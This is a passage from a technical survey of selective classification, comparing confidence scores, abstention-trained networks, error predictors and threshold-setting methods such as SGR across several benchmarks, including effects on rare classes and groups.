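and the ranking depends on a sum over several rivals. For input A, the sum at $T=1$ consists almost entirely of one term, $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. For input B, it has three equal terms of $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$, which add up to 0.669. Halving the temperature squares each term. A's sum falls to 0.368 and B's falls much further, to 0.149, because squaring shrinks three small terms more than one large one.

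| Temperature | Softmax response of A | Softmax response of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.599 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.870 | B |

The order changes at $T = 1/\ln 3 \approx 0.91$. As the temperature approaches zero, the closest rival's term dominates the sum and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. At very high temperatures, the ranking approaches one based on the gap between the winning logit and the average logit, which places A higher. Temperature scaling doesn't change the rankings by maximum logit or logit margin, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves their order.

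The example also shows that two networks with identical predictions can produce different risk–coverage curves if one network's logits are twice as large as the other's. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies this sensitivity to scale as a critical weakness of softmax-based scores. Cattelan and Silva use this sensitivity by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest AURC on held-out examples. They cite results from Galil and colleagues in which choosing the temperature for calibration improved ranking for some networks and worsened it for others.

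### Averaging predictions and measuring disagreement

Deep ensembles train several networks on the same data, each with different random initial weights and order of examples, because a single network may be confident only by an accident of its training. Ding, Cao and Luo, in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (2023), average the networks' softmax outputs, predict the class with the highest average and use that average as the confidence score.

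Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, because each pass switches off random units and so uses what *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as a random sub-network of the full model. The network must have dropout layers, which are normally used to reduce overfitting during training. The amount of computation depends on the number of passes. Jaeger and colleagues use 50 per image, while Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, use 100 for classification and 200 for regression.

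Several predictions can yield quite different scores. The table shows a case with two classes, where the members agree on input P but split evenly on input Q.

| | P: every member gives (0.6, 0.4) | Q: half give (0.95, 0.05), half give (0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response of the average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of the softmax responses | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.67 | 0.67 |
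| Average of the entropies | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of the first class | 0 | 0.35 |

The averaged outputs are identical for P and Q, so the first and third rows have the same values for both inputs. Jaeger and colleagues call the entropy of the average "predictive entropy" and the average of the entropies "expected entropy". The difference between the two is zero for P and 0.29 for Q, so it measures disagreement.

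A score based only on disagreement doesn't detect inputs that are equally ambiguous to all members. If every member gave (0.99, 0.01) on a third input, the disagreement would be zero, as it is for P, although the ensemble's estimated chance of error is 1% for this input and 40% for P. Disagreement should detect errors that arise because the training data didn't settle the answer, so another training run might have given a different one. The softmax response of the average falls both when members disagree and when they all give ambiguous predictions, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

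Papers use the same names for different rows of the table. Pugnana and colleagues define "average softmax response" as the mean of the members' own maxima. That formula gives the divided ensemble a confidence of 0.85 on Q, higher than the unanimous ensemble's on P, whereas the version Ding and colleagues use gives 0.60 on Q. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) calls the entropy of the average a disagreement metric, but this entropy is just as high when the members agree on (0.6, 0.4) as when they disagree and average to it. For Monte Carlo dropout, Ding and colleagues describe a score equal to minus the variance of the largest softmax output. Code for this score must track one fixed class across the passes, because the maxima of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) are both 0.95 and so have zero variance.

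Ding and colleagues also investigated where the benefit of an ensemble comes from. On three image and three text datasets, they measured how far the members' outputs spread around their average and split the test inputs at the median spread. They then used the ensemble on one half and a single network on the other. Using the ensemble on the high-spread half gave almost the same risk–coverage curve as the full ensemble, while using it on the low-spread half gave almost the same curve as a single network.

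Ding and colleagues' proof explains why averaging the members' outputs affects the top of the ranking. For the average of five members to reach 0.99, no member can be below 0.95, because their shortfalls from 1 can add up to at most 0.05. One member with a low enough score can therefore keep an input out of the most trusted group. The proof assumes two kinds of input, those on which all members give identical outputs and those on which their outputs vary. For the second kind, the probability of an ensemble score of at least $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-t)^M$, where $M$ is the number of members. As the threshold rises, these inputs become rare among the accepted ones. If single networks also make more errors on them and sometimes give them scores close to 1, the ensemble has a lower selective risk than a single network over some range of coverage. However, when all members confidently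 make the same mistake, the ensemble makes it too.

Cattelan and Silva leave ensembles out of their comparison of scores. They cite evidence that ensembles may just be better classifiers, with no advantage in estimating uncertainty, and they object to the computation needed to run several passes. Distillation can reduce that computation by training one network to imitate the whole ensemble. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes another method, which needs only one training run. It saves intermediate versions of the network and measures how much their predictions for an input differ from the final network's prediction. A prediction that keeps changing during training should be less trustworthy than one that settles early. Users of a published network rarely have these intermediate versions.

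### Networks trained to abstain

The methods described so far take a network trained to answer every input and derive a score from it after training. Another group changes the training so that the network learns an output for abstention. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) calls methods in this second group "ad hoc", as opposed to post hoc.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derive their loss from a horse race. A gambler divides a stake among $C$ horses and may hold part of it back. A bet on the winner pays $o$ times its size, the other bets are lost, and the money held back keeps its value. The network's $C$ class outputs $p_1,\dots,p_C$ play the part of the bets, and an additional output $a$ is the reserve. All of them come from one softmax, so they sum to 1. If the correct class is $y$, the gambler ends the race with $o\,p_y + a$, and the loss is

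$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DG}} = -\ln(o\,p_y + a).
$$

Without a reserve, this loss equals ordinary cross-entropy up to a constant. The payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and the number of classes, $C$. The best strategy is to reserve everything if $o$ is below 1, because even a winning bet loses money, and to reserve nothing if $o$ is above $C$, because betting equally on every horse guarantees a profit. After training, $a$ serves as the abstention score, and the same network can be used at any threshold.

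Liu and colleagues note that the best bets can be calculated without a network when the class probabilities are known. Let $q$ be the true probability of the most likely class. With a payoff of 2, the gambler should hold $2(1-q)$ of the stake in reserve, which is 0.2 when $q=0.9$ and 0.8 when $q=0.6$, and the whole stake when $q$ is 0.5 or less. Ranking inputs by this reserve gives the same order as Chow's rule, except that all inputs with $q$ at or below 0.5 are tied.

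With a payoff above 2, even the ideal reserve can rank images in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues use a payoff of 2.6 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Suppose that, at this payoff, one image has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, while another has 0.7 for one class and 0.05 for each of six others. On the first image, the gambler gains by betting on both leading classes and reserves 0.22. On the second, the gambler bets on one class and reserves 0.49. The first image therefore ranks as more trustworthy by abstention score, although its prediction has a 50% chance of being right, against 70% for the second. Ranking by largest bet, 0.42 for the first image and 0.51 for the second, gives the correct order.

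Liu and colleagues argue that Deep Gamblers should also reject unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small network on two overlapping clusters of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and added a third cluster around (5, −5) at test time. The network rejected the new cluster only after most other points when it used an entropy-based score, but about as early as the points between the training clusters when it used the abstention score. However, the new cluster lies on the line that best separates the two classes, so its points are ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, and the experiment does not show that the method would reject unfamiliar points elsewhere.

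The payoff in Deep Gamblers is the same for every training example. Self-Adaptive Training, which Huang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), also adds an abstention output but uses the network's own predictions to find difficult examples. Each training example has a target $u$, which starts with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. After an optional warm-up period, training updates the target in every epoch, that is, in every pass through the training data:

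$$
u \leftarrow \gamma u + (1-\gamma)\,p.
$$

Pugnana and colleagues give the loss as

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAT}} = -\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{C} u_k \ln p_k + (1-u_y)\ln a\Big].
$$

Some versions keep only the labelled class in the sum. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a high probability, $u_y$ stays near 1 and the abstention term has almost no weight. The weight grows if that probability stays low. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), the longer version of the paper, uses $\gamma = 0.99$, no warm-up and 300 epochs. By the end, the original label makes up $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ of the target. For an image whose labelled class has stayed at a probability of 0.2, $u_y$ has fallen to 0.24 and the abstention term has a weight of 0.76. The method should therefore abstain on inputs similar to training examples that were mislabelled or that the network never learned to classify.

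Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet fixes the desired coverage before training. They defend this with an exam on ten topics in which students need to answer only five questions. A student who prepares the five easiest topics should do better than one who divides the same effort among all ten. SelectiveNet has a shared body and three sets of final layers, called heads. One head predicts the class, one outputs a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 for selection, and an auxiliary head predicts the class a second time. For a target coverage $c$, the loss is

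$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SN}} = \alpha\left(\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{pred}}}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda\max(0,\,c-\bar g)^2\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i^{\text{aux}},
$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{pred}}$ and $\ell_i^{\text{aux}}$ are the losses of the two class predictions and $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the training examples. The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk. An example with $g$ near zero hardly affects it, so the network could lower the loss by selecting only the easiest examples. The next term penalises coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32, so a coverage 10 percentage points too low adds 0.32 inside the brackets. The auxiliary head has to classify every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the data before the shared body had learned useful features, and it might settle on the wrong part.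 After training, the auxiliary head is no longer needed.

SelectiveNet should perform best at the coverage it was trained for. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate version for each of six coverages, so the points in their risk–coverage results come from different networks. Training a network for each coverage makes the method slow to benchmark. Pugnana and colleagues tested seven target coverages but tuned the settings for only three of them, because tuning could take more than 15 days on a large dataset.

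### Discarding the trained abstention output

A network trained to abstain may do well because its abstention output ranks predictions well or because the changed training made it a better classifier, and the original comparisons do not separate these two effects. In the CIFAR-10 results in *Self-Adaptive Training*, the new network has an error rate of 6.05% before it abstains on anything, against 6.79% for the ordinary network. The paper also copies the older methods' results from their original publications, so other training details may have differed.

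In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the selection score. They trained networks with SelectiveNet, Self-Adaptive Training and similar methods, then ignored the learned abstention or selection outputs and ranked predictions by the same network's softmax response. The softmax response outperformed those outputs on all their datasets and at all coverages, and it needs no extra computation. Cattelan and Silva cite this result as a reason to regard the softmax response as a strong baseline.

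Feng and colleagues conclude that these training methods work because they produce a classifier that generalises better, and that the selection score should come from the classifier itself. They also suspect that the additional class in the loss causes overfitting to easy examples. To counter this, they add the average entropy of the predictions to the loss, which pushes the network towards more decisive class probabilities. Liu and colleagues had already made a similar point about Deep Gamblers, arguing that the method's core is the better internal representation the loss produces and that the rejection score is secondary. The two-class tie in the SVHN example gives another possible reason not to use the abstention output as the selection score, at least for Deep Gamblers with a high payoff, where that output would misorder inputs even after perfect training.

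A fair test of a method that trains a network to abstain needs three curves: one for the softmax response of an ordinary network, one for the softmax response of the specially trained network, and one for the trained network's abstention output. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the score. Pugnana and colleagues include the variants needed for these comparisons, and Jaeger and colleagues test Deep Gamblers with both kinds of score.

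### Predicting errors with a second model

A separate model can also learn which predictions are wrong. This leaves the classifier unchanged, but the second model needs examples of errors.

ConfidNet, by Corbière and colleagues (2019), estimates $p_y$, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If a picture of a bear receives 0.9 for "ape" and 0.1 for "bear", the softmax response is 0.9, but $p_y$ is 0.1. Whenever $p_y$ exceeds one half, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. It would make a good confidence score, but computing it requires the label. Pugnana and colleagues describe how ConfidNet learns to estimate it. After an ordinary classifier is trained, new layers replace its final part and learn to output a number $\kappa(x)$ that minimises the squared difference $(\kappa(x) - p_y)^2$, while the main body stays fixed.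 ConfidNet should detect confident errors that can be recognised from the network's features. But a network that fits its training data almost perfectly gives nearly every training example a high $p_y$, which leaves few low values to learn from.

Franc and colleagues avoid this problem by training the classifier on half of the data and an error predictor on the other half. The predictor then learns from examples the classifier hasn't seen, but the classifier has half as much training data. Their REG method trains the predictor to match the loss on each example. With the 0/1 loss, the best possible output is the probability of an error at that input. SELE uses the same split but learns from pairs of examples. Its training loss falls when errors get higher uncertainty than other examples, so it learns a ranking rather than a probability.

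Kamath and colleagues (2020) developed a calibrator for systems that answer questions about a text. It is a small classifier trained to predict whether the main model's answer is right. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* uses the same idea for image classifiers. Its calibrator takes all the softmax outputs as input. A small neural network worked better on these inputs than a random forest did, and better than a neural network that used the last layer's features.

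The calibrator helps with abstention only if it improves the ranking. It can do so by using additional information, such as the probability of the second most likely class, or by learning that the model is less reliable for some classes. It also learns the model's errors on a particular dataset, and the model may make different errors after a shift.

### Distance from the training data

All scores based on logits share a blind spot for inputs far from the training data. Feature-distance scores measure how unusual the input is. The Mahalanobis distance uses the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes in a late layer. From the training data, it requires the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The confidence score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

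$$
s(x) = -\min_k\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_k).
$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. To see what this score adds and what it misses, suppose there are two equally common classes and only one feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes and has a mean of −2 in one and 2 in the other.

| Feature value | Softmax response with true probabilities | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Ratio of distances |
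|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | over 0.9999 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | over 0.9999 | 9,604 | 1.04 |

At 0, the input lies exactly between the classes and the prediction is no better than chance. At 4, the prediction is almost certainly right. The Mahalanobis distance is the same for both inputs because it measures only the distance to the nearest class. At 100, the input is unlike anything in the training data, and the Mahalanobis distance is very large, but the softmax response is still close to 1. The Mahalanobis distance should therefore detect unfamiliar inputs, and the softmax response should detect ambiguous ones.

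The last column shows the distance to the other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. Trust Score, which Ding and colleagues list among the post-hoc methods, uses a similar ratio. In this example, the ratio gives low confidence to both the ambiguous and the remote input. Real features have hundreds of dimensions and seldom follow a normal distribution, so neither score is guaranteed to behave as neatly on a trained network.

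### Requirements and costs

Any of these methods may need held-out inputs to set a threshold. The table lists only what it takes to obtain the score.

| Method | Training | Data needed for the score | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, entropy, Gini index, maximum logit, margins | None | None | One pass |
| Temperature scaling | None | Labelled held-out examples to choose $T$ | One pass |
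| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | None beyond the training set | One pass per member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network has dropout layers | None | 50 to 100 passes in the image studies above |
| Disagreement between checkpoints | One run with saved intermediate versions | None beyond the training set | One pass per saved version |
| Deep Gamblers | Retraining with an abstention output | Held-out examples to choose the payoff | One pass |
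| Self-Adaptive Training | Retraining with an abstention output | Stored targets for all training examples | One pass |
| SelectiveNet | Retraining for each target coverage | None beyond the training set | One pass |
| ConfidNet | Additional layers on a fixed classifier | Labelled training examples | One pass plus the additional layers |
| REG and SELE | Classifier and error predictor | Half of the training set for the error predictor | One pass plus the error predictor |
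| Calibrator | A small second classifier | Labelled examples, including errors | One pass plus the small classifier |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Features and labels of the training examples | One pass plus one distance per class |

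## Comparing methods and setting a threshold on in-distribution data

In-distribution data are the easiest test for an abstention method. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets in this setting, while earlier evaluations had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets, mostly of images. Their procedure is a good model for new comparisons.

### A procedure for comparing methods

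Twenty of the datasets contain images and 24 contain tabular data, such as bank or credit records. Two of the methods, PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS, work only with two classes. The benchmark therefore compares all 18 methods on the 24 two-class datasets and 16 methods on the other 20. All methods use the same network architecture on each dataset, so no method benefits from a larger network.

Pugnana and colleagues divide each dataset at random into four parts.

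| Part | Use | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 60% | Fits the network | |
| Calibration, 10% | Sets the threshold | Networks are more confident on examples they have trained on, so a threshold from the training data would be too strict |
| Validation, 10% | Chooses the settings | Choosing settings on the test set would favour methods with many settings to adjust |
| Test, 20% | Measures error and coverage | Data that shaped the system would make it look better than it is |

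Each tuning run has 20 trials and keeps the most accurate configuration whose coverage is within 5 percentage points of the target. This guards against a common bias, where researchers tune their own method carefully but run older ones with default settings. To save computation, methods with the same training loss share their settings. For example, the ensemble's ten networks use the settings found for a single network with the softmax response.

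The researchers evaluate the methods at seven target coverages between 70% and 99%, because two risk–coverage curves can cross and a single coverage might favour either method. They also draw 100 bootstrap samples from each test set, each the same size as the test set and drawn with replacement. The spread of the results over these samples indicates how much they depend on which examples are in the test set.

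Error rates on different datasets are hard to compare. An error rate of 5% is excellent if always guessing the most common class would be wrong half the time, and poor if that guess would be wrong only 6% of the time. Pugnana and colleagues therefore report a relative error rate:

$$
\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{selective risk of the classifier}}{\text{selective risk of always predicting the most common class}}
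$$

Both risks are measured on the same accepted inputs. A value of 0 means no errors, and a value of 1 means the classifier does no better than the constant guess.

A few datasets with large differences could still dominate an average, so the statistical tests use ranks, from 1 for the best method to 18 for the worst. The Friedman test first checks whether the methods' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. Eighteen methods form 153 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would report about eight false differences. The Nemenyi test avoids this by demanding a larger gap in average rank, the critical difference. For $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, its standard form is

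$$
\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},
$$

where $q$ is about 3.49 for 18 methods at the 5% level. If each of the 24 two-class datasets counts once, the critical difference is 5.4 places. A method with an average rank of 4 would then be indistinguishable from one with an average rank of 9. The test gives good protection against false winners but can easily miss a real difference, so a tie in this test does not mean that two methods are equally good.

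### Small differences at the top

The table gives the average relative error rates of the two best and the two worst methods on each kind of task.

| Task | Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Ensemble, averaged softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 |
| Two classes | Single network, softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 |
| Two classes | REG | 0.544 | 0.529 |
| Two classes | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 |
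| More classes | Ensemble, averaged softmax response | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| More classes | Single network, softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| More classes | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| More classes | REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble with averaged softmax response has the best average rank at every coverage on both kinds of task. On two-class data at 70% coverage, the single network has a slightly lower relative error than the ensemble, which is possible because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. The Nemenyi test finds no significant differences among the top 8 to 14 methods, depending on the task and the coverage. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that readers should be cautious about claims that recent methods are superior.

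With more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error is about 8% lower than the single network's both at 99% coverage, where neither rejects much, and at 70%. If the ensemble's scores ranked errors much better, this gap should widen as the system abstains more. The steady gap fits the view Cattelan and Silva cite, that ensembles are mainly better classifiers. A user who has one trained network and can't train nine more therefore loses some accuracy, but probably not much ability to detect errors.

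Nine methods, including REG, SELE, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and PLUGINAUC, did significantly worse than the leaders at least once. REG and SELE train the classifier on half of the training data, which helps explain why they are already behind at 99% coverage. REG's score also appears to be poor, since its relative error on tasks with more than two classes is the same at 70% coverage as at 99%. The ensemble is also among the nine when it uses an entropy-based score to rank its predictions. The same ten networks come first with the averaged softmax response, so the worse result is due to the score alone.

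### Which classes and groups the system rejects

The average error rate can improve even when the system abstains on almost all inputs from one class. Pugnana and colleagues examined this on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of the examples. They divided the rare class's share of the accepted inputs by its share of the whole dataset, so a value of 1 means abstention leaves the class balance unchanged. At 70% coverage, the value was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. SelectiveNet had the lowest, at 0.375, followed by Deep Gamblers at 0.413. Only AUCROSS (0.997) and PLUGINAUC (1.05) stayed near 1.

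This effect can occur even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of whom will default, and its model outputs each applicant's true probability of default. The probability is 5% for 700 applicants, 40% for 200 and 85% for 100. The model predicts "repay" for the first two groups and "default" for the third, so its confidence is 0.95, 0.6 and 0.85 respectively. Chow's rule therefore rejects the 40% group first and the 85% group next.

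| Coverage | Selective risk | Defaulters among accepted | Accuracy on accepted defaulters | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 20% | 42.5% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 6.25% | 15% | 70.8% | 0.42 |
| 70% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1 |

At 70% coverage, the system has the lowest selective risk in the table, but it predicts "repay" for everyone it accepts and misses all 35 defaulters among them. The model rarely assigns as much confidence to a default as to a repayment, because defaults are rare and many applicants who repay show the same signs. The applicants ranked highest by confidence are therefore mostly those predicted to repay. PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS avoid this by rejecting a different band of scores, but their selective risk is higher.

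The last column also shows a weakness of the relative error rate, which rises to 1 even though the selective risk has fallen. This happens because guessing "repay" for everyone also becomes more accurate once most defaulters are gone. On imbalanced data, a benchmark should therefore report the selective risk alongside the relative error rate.

Abstention also changes the mix of applicants that human reviewers see. In the example, 165 of the 300 applicants on whom the model abstains are defaulters. Pugnana and colleagues worry that reviewers could learn to treat abstention as a sign of a bad applicant and then judge the other 135 unfairly.

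Groups other than classes can suffer in the same way. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, formed groups by combining the label with an attribute that often accompanies it. In chest X-rays, for example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other support device. These patients matter most clinically, because some may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

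On all five datasets in the study, average accuracy rose as the softmax response rejected more inputs. But accuracy on the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, fell on CelebA, where the network classifies hair colour in photographs of faces and gender is the accompanying attribute. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage dropped to 50%, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two widened. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

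Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold $t$ rejects every prediction whose margin is between $-t$ and $t$. The table shows the effect of this rule on two groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Accuracy with a mean margin of 1 | Accuracy with a mean margin of −0.5 |
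|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 8.5% |

In the group with the mean of −0.5, raising the threshold removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that accuracy rises with the threshold if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and falls if it is lower. Their proof applies to symmetric distributions that meet a condition on their shape, including the normal distribution.

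The proof suggests improving accuracy on the worst group before the system abstains on anything. When networks were trained to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, abstention consistently raised accuracy on the worst group too. This method requires a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack. Where there are too few labels for training, a benchmark can still use them to report accuracy and coverage for each group.

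### Setting the threshold for a target coverage

A bank that can review 30% of its applications by hand needs a system that answers the other 70%. To set the threshold, the bank computes confidence scores for the calibration examples and picks the value that 70% of the scores meet or exceed. This step needs no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the predictions are right.

Coverage on new inputs will differ slightly from the target. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 70%, the choice of calibration examples alone gives the true coverage a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Even a sound method should therefore miss its target slightly about half the time. Pugnana and colleagues found roughly this on two-class data, where the methods met the target in 40% to 57% of cases. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the best method met the target in nearly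 98% of cases. On data with more classes and a tolerance of 5 points, only ConfidNet and a variant of SelectiveNet sometimes missed the target.

The SCROSS method sets a threshold without a calibration set. It splits the available data into five parts, trains a network on four and uses softmax response to score the fifth, and repeats this until every example has a score from a network that did not train on it. It then sets the threshold from all these scores. This uses more data but requires several training runs.

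### Setting the threshold for a target error

Setting a threshold for a maximum error rate is harder. The loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on the calibration set within the target may do so only because that set happened to contain few errors above the threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposed an algorithm to deal with this, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled calibration examples, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then runs as follows.

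1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle example as a trial threshold.
3. Count the accepted examples $n$ and the errors $k$ among them.
4. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk.
5. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a looser threshold, halfway through the examples on the looser side. Otherwise try a stricter one in the same way.
6. Stop after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ trials, and return the last threshold with its bound.

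The bound in step 4 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$
\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}.
$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ accepted examples if the true error rate is $b$. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration examples, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but with $\delta = 0.001$ and no correction for the search, the bound is about 2.4%. If the true error rate were 2.4%, a sample of this size would contain 10 or fewer errors about once in a thousand times.

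Dividing by $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ corrects for the search, since each additional threshold tried raises the chance that one looks safe by luck. With 2,000 calibration examples, the search tries 11 thresholds, and the correction raises the bound from 2.4% to about 2.8%. At the same level, certifying an error rate of 1% requires about 930 accepted calibration examples with no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with the softmax response on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They had rejected Monte Carlo dropout as a score because of its results on ImageNet, where its error rate at 60% coverage was over 20%, against 10% for the softmax response. The two scores matched on both CIFAR datasets. In all 38 combinations of network, task and target error, SGR kept the error on separate test images below the target. With a target of 1%, one network made predictions for 79%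 of CIFAR-10 images, with a test error of 0.9%.

However, the published bounds look too low. In that CIFAR-10 run, the threshold accepted about 3,900 calibration images with about 31 errors. The equation then gives a bound of 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, even without the correction for the search, but the paper lists 0.99%. Applying the algorithm strictly would probably have given lower coverage. The proof sketch also treats each trial threshold as fixed in advance, although from the second trial onwards the threshold depends on the calibration labels. A safer design fixes a list of candidate thresholds before those labels are examined and corrects for the length of the whole list.

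SGR also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs shift.

### SGR at strict targets

Pugnana and colleagues applied SGR to 16 methods with $\delta = 0.001$. They set four targets for each dataset: the error rate of always guessing the most common class, and a half, a fifth and a tenth of that rate. If that rate is 20%, the targets are 20%, 10%, 4% and 2%.

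At the loosest target error rate, SCROSS answered 99.9% of inputs on average and the ensemble with averaged softmax response 97%. At the strictest, SCROSS answered 55.8% and the ensemble 48.1%. The ensemble's error was then about a third of the target, so it might have been able to answer many more inputs without exceeding it. By contrast, REG's error averaged almost three times the strictest target, and a variant of SelectiveNet reached 1.84 times the target.

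Pugnana and colleagues conclude that SGR often fails when the target is strict. This need not contradict the theorem, because SGR returns its last threshold and bound even if the bound is above the target. One of the 44 datasets, a set of breast scans, has only 78 calibration images. If SGR uses those images and accepts all of them without an error, its bound is still about 10.7%, so no confidence score could meet the strictest target for this dataset, which is 2.7%. In addition, REG's error rate hardly falls as it abstains more, so it may have no threshold that is safe enough.

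An operator should therefore compare the returned bound with the target and leave every input unanswered if the bound is higher. A benchmark should count such cases separately, because reporting that no threshold qualifies is much less dangerous than accepting an error rate three times the permitted one.

### Limits of the benchmark and newer results

Pugnana and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so their ranking might change with another network. They also trained on only one split of each dataset. The bootstrap samples account for chance variation in the test set, but a second training run could produce a different network and change which method ranks first. The benchmark contains no text, audio or time series. It also omits models built from decision trees, which often outperform neural networks on tabular data.

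In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) address some of these gaps with three training runs per method on ImageNet, which is more than twice as large as any of the 44 datasets. With a ResNet-50 as the base network, a single model was again highly competitive. The methods that beat it represent uncertainty either as a probability distribution over possible predictions or as a set of them. Hofman and colleagues conclude that this choice matters less than how the underlying ensemble is built. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output both class probabilities and the amount of evidence behind them, did consistently worse than the single model.

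As in the earlier benchmark, averaging several networks helps somewhat, and more elaborate single-network methods can do worse than the softmax response. Hofman and colleagues measure the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, which equals 1 minus the AURC. This area increases with a model's overall accuracy as well as with how well it ranks errors, so the results don't show whether ensembles rank errors better. The ensembles took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model.

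*ShiftGuard* tests five confidence scores on the same classifier, a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so differences in its results can come only from the scores. Two of the scores combine several signals in a logistic regression fitted to predict errors. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of its predicted class, a simpler measure than the Mahalanobis distance.

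| Score | Failure AUROC | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 281 |
| Softmax response and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | 461 |
| All three signals | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | 286 |

Adding the distance made the combined score worse at ranking errors, mainly among the most trusted images. Failure AUROC fell by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049) in a paired bootstrap, which compares two scores on the same resampled test images. The intervals for the differences among the three scores without distance all include zero. The score with all three signals was slightly better calibrated than the two-signal score.

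*ShiftGuard* sets thresholds with the same kind of bound as SGR, but fixes its candidate thresholds in advance and corrects for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. If no candidate meets the target, it reports "not certified" and accepts nothing. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error of 5%, the model answered 84.8% of the test images using entropy, with an error rate of 2.05%, and 80.6% using the three-signal score. With 250 calibration images, it still answered 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold could be certified for either score that used distance. At that size, the correction rules out any threshold that accepts fewer than 171 of the 250 images, even if it accepts no errors, so one or two confident mistakes can leave a score with no certified threshold.

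These results come from a single training run on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about feature distances in general. But they fit the pattern in the two larger studies, where some elaborate methods did worse than a simple confidence score from an ordinary network.

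## Testing existing methods under distribution shift

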